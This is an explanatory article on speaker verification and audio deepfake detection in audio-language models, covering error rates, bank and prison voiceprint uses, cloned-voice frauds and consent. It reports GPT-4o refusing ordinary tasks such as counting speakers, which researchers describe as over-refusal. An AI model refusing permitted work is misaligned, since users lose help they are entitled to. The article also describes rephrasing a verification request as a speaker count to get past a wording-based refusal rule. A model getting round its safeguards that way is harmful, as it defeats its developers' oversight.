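# Speaker verification and audio deepfake detection: dual uses and refusals in audio-language models

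## What the two tasks are and how audio-language models take them on

Speaker verification means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, and audio deepfake detection means deciding whether a machine generated or altered a recording. Both began as jobs for specialised software, and government tests of speaker recognition go back to 1996, according to the evaluation plan of the US standards institute, NIST (2024). Today anyone with a suitable voice assistant can give a general-purpose AI model the audio and ask "Are these two clips the same person?" or "Is this recording real?" A model of this kind is an audio-language model, a language model that accepts recorded sound as input and answers in text or speech.

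A model may refuse either task. Speaker verification is close to identifying a speaker, and some developers do not want their models to recognise people. OpenAI trained GPT-4o, an early and widely used audio-language model, to refuse to identify people from their voices, according to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It did this in post-training, the stage after the main training run in which a developer shapes how a model behaves, including what it refuses.

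Deepfake detection is harder to object to, since a person who asks whether a recording is fake is usually trying not to be fooled. Yet when Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on a large collection of audio tasks in *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, it refused nearly all requests to detect faked instruments, background scenes and singing. They suggested that OpenAI may have trained the model to block deepfake detection, but this is an outside guess, and they note that these tasks match none of OpenAI's published restricted categories. For other refusals, such as those on classifying musical chords, they suggest that the model declines tasks it would probably get wrong. That could also explain why it refuses to detect fakes, in which case removing a rule against deepfake detection would not make the model able to do it.

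### Four questions about one pair of clips

Suppose a man has an old family video of his daughter speaking and a new voicemail in which a voice that sounds like hers asks for money. He could ask a machine four questions about these clips.

Speaker verification takes both clips and returns a yes or no answer on whether the voice on the voicemail belongs to the person in the video. This one-to-one check doesn't need the person's name. Speaker identification takes only the voicemail and returns a name, either by comparing the voice with many known voices or, in an audio-language model, by using what the model learned about particular voices in training. Attribute inference returns facts about the speaker. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on eight of them: age, gender, accent, weight, health, education, income and social stratum. Deepfake detection also takes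 only the voicemail, but checks whether a machine made or altered the recording.

A recording can match a person's voice and still be fake. *MOZAIC* (Raza, Hafez and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of audio-video deepfakes, gives a model a reference clip known to be real and a second clip, and the model must choose among four answers: real and the same person, real but a different person, a fake of this person, or a fake of someone else. If the voicemail is a good cloned voice, meaning synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, the right answer is "a fake of this person". The question "same person?" then has no clear answer, because the voice is the daughter's but she never spoke. A system that measures only how similar two voices are will tend to return yes. *MOZAIC* used a verification network to check that its converted voices were close to the intended target.

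A bank that lets customers log in by voice needs to reject both human impostors and faked speech. *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues, 2026) defines a decision with three outcomes: the genuine target speaker, a human impostor, or a spoof. Any synthetic or converted speech counts as a spoof, whoever it imitates.

Verification can also be used for identification. Someone who holds 10,000 labelled recordings can check an unknown voice against each of them and keep the matches. Lin and colleagues call verification "fundamentally" a form of identification, which is right for bulk checks like this but overstated for a single pair, because the user must already have a recording of the person they suspect. Checking in bulk also produces more false matches. A system that wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000 will produce about ten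 wrong names from a list of 10,000.

### From a recording to a decision

*ReDimNet2+* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent dedicated verification system. The software takes recordings sampled 16,000 times a second, cuts a stretch from each (four seconds in the paper's tests) and converts it into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A neural network then turns the spectrogram into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that serves as the voiceprint, which the field calls a speaker embedding.

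The list of numbers, or vector, gets its meaning from training, and no single number in it has to represent pitch or accent. Borodin and colleagues used about 8,675 hours of speech from 63,934 speakers, with an objective that rewards the network for telling those speakers apart. After enough training, two recordings of one person yield vectors that point in nearly the same direction, even if the words, room and microphone differ, while vectors from different people point in different directions. The network can then do this for people whose voices were not in the training data.

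The system scales both vectors to length one and computes their cosine similarity by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The maximum score is 1. With simplified voiceprints of three numbers each, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0) score 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) score 0.48. The system accepts the pair as one speaker if the score reaches a threshold that its operator has chosen.

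It can go wrong in two ways. A false match accepts two different speakers as one, and a false non-match rejects two recordings of the same speaker. Take 1,000 same-speaker pairs and 1,000 different-speaker pairs, and suppose the results come out as follows (the figures are invented for illustration):

| Threshold | Different-speaker pairs accepted | Same-speaker pairs rejected | False match rate | False non-match rate |
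|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 200 | 5 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 0.30 | 90 | 15 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 0.40 | 40 | 40 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.50 | 12 | 110 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 260 | 0.1% | 26% |

Raising the threshold makes the system reject more pairs of recordings from different speakers, but also more pairs from the same speaker. At 0.40, it wrongly accepts 4% of different-speaker pairs and wrongly rejects 4% of same-speaker pairs, so its equal error rate is 4%. Researchers like this measure because it summarizes a system's performance without requiring them to justify a threshold. On a standard test made from celebrity interviews, Borodin and colleagues report an equal error rate of 0.35%, which rises to 1.99% when they degrade the recordings in 26 ways, including filtering and compression.

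It is often a poor place to run a system, though. NIST scores its evaluations on the assumption that only one trial in 100, or one in 200, really involves the target speaker, and it charges the same for each error of either kind. It scales the cost so that rejecting every pair unheard costs exactly 1. At one in 100 the formula is:

cost = false non-match rate + 99 × false match rate

For the invented system, this gives 0.04 + 99 × 0.04 = 4.0 at the equal-error threshold, which is four times as bad as rejecting every pair without listening. At a threshold of 0.60, it gives 0.26 + 99 × 0.001, or about 0.36. When nearly all the pairs come from different speakers, the stricter threshold does better even though it rejects about a quarter of the genuine pairs.

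In real systems, too, the equal error rate can be much lower than the share of same-speaker pairs rejected at a strict threshold. Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Beyond ROC-AUC*, measured an equal error rate of 0.9% for ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used verification network. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 1,000, it rejected about 5% of same-speaker pairs. An older network, x-vector, had an equal error rate of 8.4% and rejected about 55% at the same false match rate. They add that a test cannot resolve a false match rate much below one divided by the number of different-speaker pairs, so the last row of the table above, which depends on a single wrongly accepted pair, is a shaky estimate.

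Another shortcoming of a bare cosine similarity is that its value, such as 0.60, is not a probability. NIST therefore requires systems to output a log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the test recording is if the target speaker is in it than if not. A score is calibrated when users can take it at face value as a log-likelihood ratio. A calibrated score of 4.6 means that the evidence favours the target speaker by about 99 to 1, just enough to offset starting odds of 1 to 99. NIST sets the threshold at this score for the one-in-100 case.

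### How a detector scores a suspected fake

A dedicated deepfake detector usually works from one recording. An encoder, often a large network that has learned the general structure of speech from unlabelled audio, turns the recording into a sequence of vectors. A small classifier then turns these into two scores, one for genuine speech and one for spoofed. Savelyeva and colleagues attach a classifier of this kind to an audio-language model and train it on labelled recordings. If the scores are 2.0 for genuine and −1.0 for spoofed, the standard conversion turns the difference of 3.0 into a 95% probability that the speech is genuine. The operator again picks a threshold, which here balances the risk of passing a fake against the risk of flagging a real recording, and the equal error rate has the same meaning as before.

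The detector has no known recording to compare with the new one, so it can rely only on traces left by the generators in its training data. Savelyeva and colleagues list unseen generators, unfamiliar speakers, recording conditions and later processing among the changes that still weaken detectors. The 95% in the example is therefore trustworthy only to the extent that the new recording resembles the training set.

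Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification*, avoided this problem by building a detector from off-the-shelf verification tools and training it only on real speech. It compares a suspect recording with genuine speech from the purported speaker and treats a poor match as a sign of forgery. They report good results on three test sets, including on impaired audio. The method needs a claimed identity to check, and it works only while cloned voices differ measurably from the real one. It also makes rules for models harder to write, since a model that must never compare voices can't use this method to detect fakes.

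### What changes in an audio-language model

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, describe a typical audio-language model as an acoustic encoder, a projector and a language model. The software divides the waveform into short overlapping windows. Ten seconds of sound at 16,000 measurements a second, with a window of 400 measurements starting every 160, gives 998 windows. The encoder turns these into vectors, and the projector converts the vectors into the numerical form that the language model uses for text. According to Wang and colleagues, the language model then receives the sound and the typed question, in that order, as one sequence and produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

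So the model answers "Are these two clips the same person?" by predicting the next word. This design has no separate voiceprint for each clip, no similarity score and no operator-set threshold. Nothing in it forces the encoder to keep what distinguishes one speaker from another. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that training for such models focuses mostly on the words, plus a few traits such as emotion and gender. Without extra training for the task, the models they tested do far worse than dedicated systems.

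Researchers can still extract a score if they have access to the model's internal probabilities. In *TS-SP*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) subtract the logarithm of the probability of "No" from that of "Yes", so that anything above zero counts as a yes. They warn that this score is not necessarily calibrated. In their results, the open model Qwen2-Audio favored "Yes" for every pair, so it was right on all the same-speaker pairs and wrong on all the others. Yet its equal error rate on the standard list that is easiest to obtain was about 33%, clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the probabilities carried some information about the speakers that was missing from the one-word answers.

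The wording of the question also shifts the model's scores. Li and colleagues trained another model specifically for verification, then asked the question in Chinese instead of English. The equal error rate hardly changed (4.50% against 4.37%), but the share of different-speaker pairs that the model got right at the zero threshold fell from 93.8% to 79.9%. A user who saw only the answers would have seen the model mistake different speakers for the same person noticeably more often.

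Commercial models usually return only text. Thebaud and colleagues asked several models for a confidence score between 0 and 100, and none used more than 16 distinct values, so an operator has few thresholds to choose from. An operator who gets only a "Yes" has no threshold to adjust and can't tell which of the two errors the model is more likely to make.

### End-to-end and cascaded designs

All of this assumes that the language model receives the sound, which it does not in many voice assistants. A cascaded system first transcribes the speech and gives the language model only the text. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models...* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that early versions of Alexa, Siri and ChatGPT's voice mode worked this way. An end-to-end model processes the sound itself, so it has access to the voice as well as the words.

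If two people read the same sentence to a cascaded system and it transcribes both correctly, its language model receives the same text twice. The model therefore can't compare the voices, spot a clone or recognise an accent. At best, it can guess from the content, such as when a speaker gives a name.

An experiment by He and colleagues shows this difference. They had 43 synthetic voices speak the same sentence, "I consider myself a great construction worker", and asked GPT-4o whether to promote the speaker. The model recommended promotion for 65% of the 20 male voices and 35% of the 23 female ones. A cascaded system would have passed on identical text each time, so the voice could not have affected the answer. Some other versions of the test showed a smaller gap or none, so the result is better evidence that the model has access to the voice than that it has a stable bias. When Wang and colleagues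 gave models transcripts instead of audio, accuracy at inferring speakers' attributes fell below random guessing.

How to interpret a refusal depends on the system's design. If a cascaded assistant replies that it cannot compare voices, the reply is accurate. The same reply from an end-to-end model may come from a rule, a lack of skill, or a mix of the two that outsiders cannot easily separate.

### Dual use, refusal and over-refusal

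Both tasks are dual-use, meaning they can serve protective or harmful ends, so developers have a reason to consider rules for them. Speaker verification can expose an impostor, but a stalker can also use it to check whether two anonymous recordings come from the same person. A forger can use a deepfake detector to test a fake before sending it.

A refusal is a reply that declines a request without attempting it, and the refusal rate is the share of requests the model refuses. Over-refusal means declining a request that the model should have answered. Identifying over-refusal requires a judgement about what the request was for, so counting refusals is not enough to measure it.

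That judgement can be awkward even for a request to count the speakers in a recording. Lin and colleagues regard this task as free of safety concerns and cite GPT-4o's refusals to do it as a sign of oversensitive safeguards. But Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, tested verification by joining two clips with a second of silence between them and asking the model how many speakers were present. An answer of "one" means that the same person speaks in both clips. A rule based on the wording of the request would block a direct question about identity but allow this one.

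## Uses and misuses of speaker verification

Banks use speaker verification to check that a caller is the customer. According to Lloyds Bank's help page *Voice ID*, the customer first phones the bank, which confirms their identity in the usual way and asks for consent to record their voice. The customer then repeats "My voice is my password" until the bank has at least three strong recordings. On later calls, the customer enters their details and says the phrase again, and the system compares it with the stored voiceprint. If the check fails, for instance because of background noise, staff ask security questions.

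Some systems don't require speakers to say a set phrase. Amazon Web Services' *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* describes a call-centre product that needed 30 seconds of ordinary speech to enrol a customer and, by default, 10 seconds to verify a caller's identity.

HSBC UK (2021) said its voice login, which then had 2.8 million active users, had stopped fraudsters from stealing almost £249 million in a year. The figure is the bank's own, and nobody can observe what a blocked caller would have stolen. It also comes from two years before journalists began using cloned voices to get into bank accounts.

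People can also use their voice to get back into an account after forgetting a password. New Zealand's tax department, Inland Revenue, runs an automated phone line on which callers can activate online accounts and reset their passwords. It requires voice ID for some of the line's options, including those for child support, and in 2015 Biometric Update's *New Zealand tax department's voice identification feature enrolls 1.4M users* reported that callers could use voice ID to reset passwords. ITPro's *AIB deploys voice biometrics for password resets* describes an older system for staff at Allied Irish Banks, which matched the employee's voice and then read out a new password. An executive at the bank thought this was safer than a helpdesk because it removed the human element, but it also removed the staff who might have noticed a suspicious call. A mistake can do more harm here than at an ordinary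 login, because whoever passes the check gets a working password and may never need the voice again.

Forensic examiners compare a recording whose speaker is in dispute, such as a threatening call, with speech known to come from a suspect. The most useful result is a likelihood ratio, because an investigator or court has to weigh the voice alongside other evidence. According to the Australian Taxation Office's *Privacy notice* (2026), the office normally creates voiceprints with consent, but sometimes creates them "to deal with suspected unauthorised access to taxation records", presumably to help it tell whether one person is behind several suspicious calls.

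A known recording can also expose an impostor during a call. Beyond Bank's *Introducing Voice ID* describes a scammer who stole documents from the mailbox of Sam, a customer of the Australian bank. She phoned the bank as Sam and failed the identity check. She then phoned Sam, pretending to be the bank, and got the missing details. When she called the bank again, staff noticed warning signs and ended the call. They reached the real Sam, locked the account and enrolled Sam's voice. About two hours later the scammer called again, and her voice did not match Sam's.

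By then the scammer had the personal details she needed and lacked only the right voice. But the staff already suspected her, and she was using her own voice, so the case is not evidence that the system can detect cloned voices. The system also let only the bank verify a caller. When the scammer rang Sam as "Beyond Bank", Sam had no voiceprint to check her against. People in that position might well turn to a general-purpose audio-language model.

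### From one comparison to a search

In a bank login, the caller claims to be someone and the system checks the voice against that one person. AWS also let call centres keep a watchlist of known fraudsters. The software compared each caller with the voiceprints on the list and scored how closely they matched. The callers had not claimed to be anyone on the list, so a match identified them, and the repeated verification amounted to speaker identification.

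Errors build up along the way. Suppose a system has a false match rate of 1%, and an investigator compares an unknown voice with recordings of 1,000 other people. The expected number of false matches is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without a false match is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.00004, or one in 23,000. At least one false match is therefore almost certain. A stricter threshold helps, but it has to be very strict:

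| False match rate | Expected false matches in 1,000 comparisons | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |

The network that rejected about 5% of genuine pairs at a 0.1% false match rate in Ahmed and Imtiaz's test would reject more at the lower rates further down the table.

Real comparisons are not fully independent, because all of them involve the same unknown voice. A speaker with a common accent and average pitch may resemble dozens of people on the list, while one with an unusual voice may resemble nobody. The average over many searches is still ten false matches, but more searches return none and others return far more than ten. Relatives are a particular problem. In 2017 Biometric Update reported that a BBC reporter and his twin had fooled HSBC's voice login without any cloning.

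A match is much weaker evidence that a person on the list is the speaker than it appears. Suppose the list contains the real speaker as well as the 1,000 strangers, and the system recognises genuine pairs 95% of the time. On average, the search will return 0.95 correct matches and ten wrong ones. Without other evidence, each person it returns has about a 9% chance of being the speaker. If the real speaker was never on the list, the chance is zero. An investigator who hears that the system "wrongly matches only 1% of strangers" could easily take a match to be 99% certain.

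A person who is wrongly matched may not know that a search took place or how many voices it covered, and without knowing how many, they can't explain why the match is weak. They may have to prove that they did not make a call. An investigator who treats the match as a lead and looks for other evidence, such as phone records or location, will usually clear them. A second voice comparison is a poorer safeguard, because the similarity that caused the first system's error may also cause the second system to match the voices.

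### Prison databases and other searches

The best-documented large programmes are in American prisons. The Intercept (2019) reported that authorities in New York and other states had quietly enrolled hundreds of thousands of incarcerated people in voiceprint databases. Software used the voiceprints to identify speakers on a call and to find other calls with a voice of interest. Some programmes, including New York's, also analysed the voices at the other end of the line to find outsiders who spoke to more than one prisoner. The evidence included New York's contracting documents and confirmation from officials in Texas, Florida, Arkansas and Arizona, according to Engadget's *US prisons are reportedly creating 'voice print' databases* (2019). The prisons said they used the systems to improve security and combat fraud.

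Those are real aims, since a prisoner who makes calls on someone else's account could, for example, be hiding contact with a witness. But the outsiders had committed no offence by answering the phone, and the same search that finds a criminal contact will also find a lawyer or a volunteer who talks to several prisoners. Larger databases also produce more false matches. One unrestricted search of 200,000 voiceprints at a false match rate of 0.1% would return about 200 wrong people. An operator can reduce that number by searching only the voices from one prison.

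County jails also run such programmes. The Appeal investigated them at about the same time and found voice recognition in jails in Arizona, Texas, Michigan and several other states. Many people in jail are awaiting trial, and the law presumes them innocent. The jails can keep their voiceprints even if prosecutors drop the charges.

The Federal Communications Commission (2025), the US telecoms regulator, set new interim price caps for calls from prisons and jails in December 2025, taking into account all the safety and security expenses that phone companies had reported. Those expenses include "biometric services" to verify callers' identities, according to Prison Phone Justice, a campaign site. If these services include voiceprints, prisoners and their families may be paying phone companies to collect their voiceprints.

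Banks have also built voiceprint databases without asking customers. An Associated Press investigation in the 2010s, carried by Fox News, found that Chase and Wells Fargo were quietly taking some callers' voiceprints to fight fraud. A customer who doesn't know that a voiceprint exists can't ask the bank to delete it or challenge a match.

Speaker verification could also expose an anonymous source. An employer who hears a disguised or unnamed employee in a broadcast could compare the voice with recordings of staff meetings. With 200 innocent employees and a false match rate of 1%, the search would falsely implicate about two of them, whether or not it found the source.

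Changing the sound of a voice only partly protects the speaker, because a listener or a machine may still pick up facts about them. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) studied 72 celebrities using only gender, age band, accent and profession. When these four facts were known correctly, they singled out 39% of the speakers, and more than half of the speakers shared their profile with at most one other person. The researchers then trained classifiers to guess the facts from a single recording, and the guesses were right 99% of the time for gender, 76% for age, 64% for accent and 53% for profession.

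They used these guesses to match an unnamed recording with one of a set of named speakers. Even a wrong guess could help, because the classifiers tended to make the same mistake about a person in both the unnamed and the named recordings. In some cases the attack worked about as well on speech altered by anonymisation software as on the original. Four facts would single out far fewer people in a much larger group, but an employer looking for a source may have only a few dozen suspects.

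A forger may also use speaker verification to check whether a cloned voice passes as its target. The request can look ordinary because it only asks whether two clips come from the same person. Researchers have legitimate reasons to do this too. *MOZAIC*, for example, used it to check the quality of its benchmark's test material. A "yes" from an audio-language model is less useful to a forger than a score from a dedicated system, and neither guarantees that a bank's system, with a different network and threshold, would accept the clone. If audio-language models refused such requests, forgers would still have a better way to test their clones.

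### How far cloned voices have weakened voice login

Biometric Update reported that a journalist got into his own Lloyds account in 2023 with an AI copy of his voice. A Wall Street Journal reporter got past a bank's voice check the same year. These tests showed that a cloned voice could pass, but not how often it would. They were also easier than a real theft in one respect, because a journalist testing their own account has the account details and can record as much of their voice as they like.

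Lloyds Bank tells customers that a voice is like a fingerprint and that "only you" will be able to get in with yours. But the bank also accepts that its system might let a machine in. On the same help page, it advises people who use speech synthesisers not to enrol, because some of these machines share a voice and could be a security risk.

By 2025 the industry's trade press treated this weakness as settled. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that summer that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication. The bankers and analysts in the article agreed that clones can fool voice checks, but they wanted to add other checks rather than drop voice authentication. Jim Mortensen, a fraud adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, recommended combining it with a PIN or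 security question and with deepfake detection. Stearns Bank also favored adding layers of security over abandoning biometrics.

American Banker surveyed 125 executives in March and April 2025. A third said their institutions had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes, 47% were preparing for attacks, and 20% had no formal plan. The question covered deepfakes in general, so the results don't show how many attacks targeted voice login.

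Figures on the growth of the threat have a similar problem. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that voice fraud against banks rose roughly 30% in 2025, after synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions had grown about twentyfold in 2024. These figures could include calls that fooled an employee rather than a voiceprint system, and counts of attacks can include failed attempts. No bank quoted in this coverage gives the share of cloned voices that get past its checks, which is the figure needed to judge how weak voice login has become.

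Many banks have kept voice verification but given it a smaller role. Wells Fargo's *Online safety and fraud protection for individuals* still encourages customers to turn it on, but the bank told KQED, a public broadcaster in California, that customers must pair it with other identity checks. Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service* advertises "No more PINs" but says riskier transactions may still require one. TIAA, an American pension provider, lets customers transfer funds after a voice check. It told PLANADVISER in 2026, for *Businesses Want Cybersecurity to Protect Voice Recordings, per Survey*, that it also has trained staff watching for unusual calls. In Britain, Halifax was still using voice recognition in November 2025, when it declined to enrol a customer who then complained. The Financial Ombudsman Service sided with the bank in *DRN-6253088*, noting that the technology does not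 suit everyone and that Halifax has other ways to check identity.

Government services seem to rely more heavily on voice. People who enrol with Services Australia, which handles welfare payments, don't need a PIN or security questions when they call, according to Australian Government Architecture's *Services Australia voice biometric solution*. In New Zealand, Inland Revenue presents voice ID and security questions as alternative ways to prove identity, on a page updated in September 2026.

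This difference largely determines how much damage a clone can do. If a voice replaces the PIN, a thief with a good clone and some basic account details may get in, but if the bank asks for both, the thief also needs the PIN. The second check only helps if the thief can't already pass it. Security questions would have done little against the woman who impersonated Sam, because she had already tricked Sam into answering them. Altman's "fully defeated" fairly describes a system that relies on the voice alone, but not one that uses the voice as an extra check.

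A bank can also test the call for synthetic speech. In the AWS product, this test ran only if the operator switched on fraud detection. An operator who enabled only authentication received a result for whose voice it was, without a score for whether the voice was real.

Amazon ended support for the product on 20 May 2026, but this is poor evidence that voice cloning was the reason. AWS said it made the decision "after careful consideration", and in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* the consultant Simon Marchand blamed Amazon's lack of expertise and investment. Amazon referred customers to Pindrop, another voice security company, which suggests that it expected them to keep checking voices.

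### Whether consent separates good uses from bad

Most of the protective uses above involve people who agreed to them, unlike most of the troubling ones, so consent is an attractive test for telling the two apart. A bank can apply it because it knows who enrolled, when, and for what purpose. Lloyds Bank, for example, confirms a customer's identity before asking for consent, and deletes the voiceprint if the customer withdraws consent.

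When a user asks an audio-language model whether two clips have the same speaker, the audio does not show whether either speaker agreed to the comparison, and the user can falsely claim to have permission. A father checking a voicemail that sounds like his daughter and a stalker trying to identify the speaker in an anonymous recording can send the model the same kind of request.

Dedicated software can't determine from a recording whether the speaker consented, either. AWS let companies enrol customers in bulk from old recordings and told them to include only people who had already agreed to biometrics. The software took in a speaker identifier and a link to the audio, and any proof of consent was in the company's records. A bank that used an audio-language model in its own call centre could keep the same records, so the problem comes more from the public chatbot setting than from the type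 of model.

Even if a model could verify permission, it would still need to know whose permission counts. A rule requiring both speakers' consent would protect impostors, because the woman pretending to be Sam would be unlikely to agree to a comparison that exposed her. A better rule would require consent only from the person whose known voice serves as the reference. This allows bank login and the check on Sam's caller, and it rules out the stalker and the employer trying to identify a source. But it also rules out a watchlist of fraudsters and a forensic comparison with an unwilling suspect, which need some other justification, such as legal authority and good grounds for suspicion. The rule could also block the father's check of the voicemail, since he may be checking it because he can't reach his daughter to ask her.

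Consent also means little without a reasonable alternative. Lloyds Bank customers can answer security questions instead of giving a voiceprint, and taxpayers can do the same with the Australian Taxation Office, though they must answer a series of questions on every call. A prisoner who must give a voiceprint to phone home has much less of a choice, even if he signs a consent form.

The purpose people agreed to can also change after they have handed over their voice. When a taxpayer asks the ATO to delete a voiceprint, the office may anonymise it and use it in fraud investigations for up to 18 months. Securus, which runs phone services for prisons, began using its archive of recorded calls to build AI tools in 2023, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*. One model drew on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. These tools look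 for talk of crime rather than matching voices, but they also reuse an archive made for another purpose. Voiceprints can be reused in the same way. Rahman and colleagues used classifiers to guess gender, age, accent and profession from voiceprints alone, so a customer who enrols for a login also supplies the data needed to infer these attributes.

Consent gives a public model a reason to be careful, but the model cannot easily test for it. The number of comparisons is easier to observe. A father needs one or two, while a search through a list of names needs hundreds. A company that monitors usage across an account could therefore spot the search even if each request looks harmless, but it would miss a stalker who compares a single pair of clips.

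## Uses and misuses of audio deepfake detection

Deepfake detection can work from a single recording and doesn't reveal who is speaking, so it avoids most of the consent problem that comes with comparing voices.

People who get calls from cloned voices have the most obvious need for deepfake detection, because they can't reliably recognise a fake by ear. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) cites research in which listeners recognised current synthetic speech as fake about 69% of the time, and states that cloning a voice takes only seconds of sample speech. A suspicious voicemail can be checked as a file, but someone on a live call would need software that analyses the call as it happens, and has to decide while the caller is pressing for an answer.

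A newsroom with a leaked recording of a minister usually has more time, but it can still publish a fake or drop a true story. In court, one side may offer a recording that the other side says is fake. The judge can call an expert and ask for the original file, but also needs to know how often the expert's method fails. An election official may learn of a damaging clip of a candidate two days before the vote. If the official wrongly announces that the clip is fake, that misleads voters.

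### The Fideuram fraud

In February 2026, fraudsters persuaded Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, to send about €95 million abroad. He first received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of Fideuram's parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. He then received a phone call, apparently from a senior partner at a prominent law firm, confirming the instruction. Two people familiar with the matter said the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

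So the scammers cloned the lawyer's voice but made the fake chief executive's request in writing. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows Corriere della Sera, the newspaper that broke the story, adds that Molesini knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm then gave the account details.

*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), which summarises a Milan court's seizure decree, puts less weight on the call. The first message came from a number that differed from the one Molesini had for the chief executive, but its familiar tone convinced him. An impostor using the lawyer's name asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement and sent a forged power of attorney, followed by eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead. Williams treats another WhatsApp message as the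 decisive confirmation. It told Fideuram's head of finance to expect a confidential request from the chairman, so the request looked genuine when it came.

These accounts are compatible. Most likely, the cloned voice backed up a request that the fraudsters had made by text and supported with forged documents. Nobody can say whether Molesini would have paid without the call. The claim that AI produced the voice comes from people close to the case, and neither Reuters nor Il Post mentions a recording or a forensic test.

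The money left in eleven transfers over three days. On the third day, a Portuguese bank that had received some of it warned Fideuram that the payments looked suspicious. Fideuram recovered more than half, but Reuters' sources said about €36 million was still missing, while Williams's figures imply about €39.5 million. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) reports that prosecutors have a suspect's name, though it may be fictitious.

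A deepfake detector could have tested only the phone call, and only if someone had recorded or monitored it. Molesini would also have needed a reason to run the test, which the unfamiliar number gave him. He could have exposed the fraud without a detector by calling the lawyer or the chief executive on a number he knew.

A detector might have made more difference in a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong that Il Post also describes. An employee was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction until he joined a video call in which a deepfake of the company's finance chief confirmed it. His employer lost $25 million. Because he was already suspicious before the call, he might well have used a detector if he'd had one. But if the detector had wrongly classified the call as real, it would have removed his doubts just as the video did.

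According to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026), Milan prosecutors are investigating two more bank frauds involving cloned voices besides the Fideuram case, one of about €24 million and one of about €2 million, and have not linked the three.

In early 2025, fraudsters impersonated Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask for money to free kidnapped journalists. The calls appeared to come from government offices in Rome, and callers posing as ministry staff passed the phone to the fake Crosetto. Reuters' *Italian police freeze cash from AI-voice scam that targeted business leaders* (2025) reported that Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later found and froze in the Netherlands. The evidence for a cloned voice is a little better here, because Crosetto said publicly that the callers had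 falsified his voice.

### How a detector can do harm

A forger with access to a detector can keep changing a fake clip until it passes. Researchers openly do something similar. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes the ImageCLEF 2026 contest, in which each team synthesised 480 utterances in the voices of 16 target speakers and was scored on audio quality multiplied by success at evading detectors. Teams in the detection half then had to spot these fakes, so the contest also helped defenders.

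A detector's feedback is of limited use to a forger, because a clip that passes one detector may fail another. Many forgers also need to fool a person rather than a detector. The Fideuram fraudsters had to convince a man who knew the lawyer, and passing a detector would have been little evidence that they could.

A detector can also discredit a genuine recording. Suppose an employee records a manager offering a bribe, and a detector wrongly flags the recording as fake. The manager could have called the recording fake without the detector, but now has a technical result to cite.

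A dishonest manager can also run a real recording through several detectors and cite only one that calls it fake. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5% of real recordings, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags this recording is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A single detector may be enough if it is poor. In October 2026, one free detector on Podonos's public leaderboard labelled all 4,524 test clips as fake, although half were real.

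A detector can also make the opposite error and label a fake as real. A newsroom that would have held back a doubtful recording may then publish it, and readers may trust it more because the newsroom says it checked. On the Podonos test, a commercial detector from Hive missed 30.5% of the fakes. Another, from Reality Defender, missed only 3.6%, but it flagged 53.7% of the real speech it accepted for testing.

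These error rates on test clips show how easily a detector could mislead someone, but not how often anyone has acted on a wrong result.

### Why an alarm is often wrong

Even if a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags only 5% of real recordings, the chance that a flagged recording is fake depends on what share of the recordings it checks are fake.

Suppose it checks 10,000 recordings and one in 100 is fake. It catches 95 of the 100 fakes. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 real recordings, which is 495. Of its 590 alarms, only 95 are right:

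95 / (95 + 495) = 16%

If half the recordings are fake, the same detector catches 4,750 of the 5,000 fakes and wrongly flags 250 of the 5,000 real recordings, so 95% of its 5,000 alarms are correct.

| Share of recordings that are fake | Fakes caught | Real recordings flagged | Alarms that are right | "Real" results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 450 | 68% | 0.6% |
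| Half | 4,750 | 250 | 95% | 5% |
| 9 in 10 | 8,550 | 50 | 99.4% | 32% |

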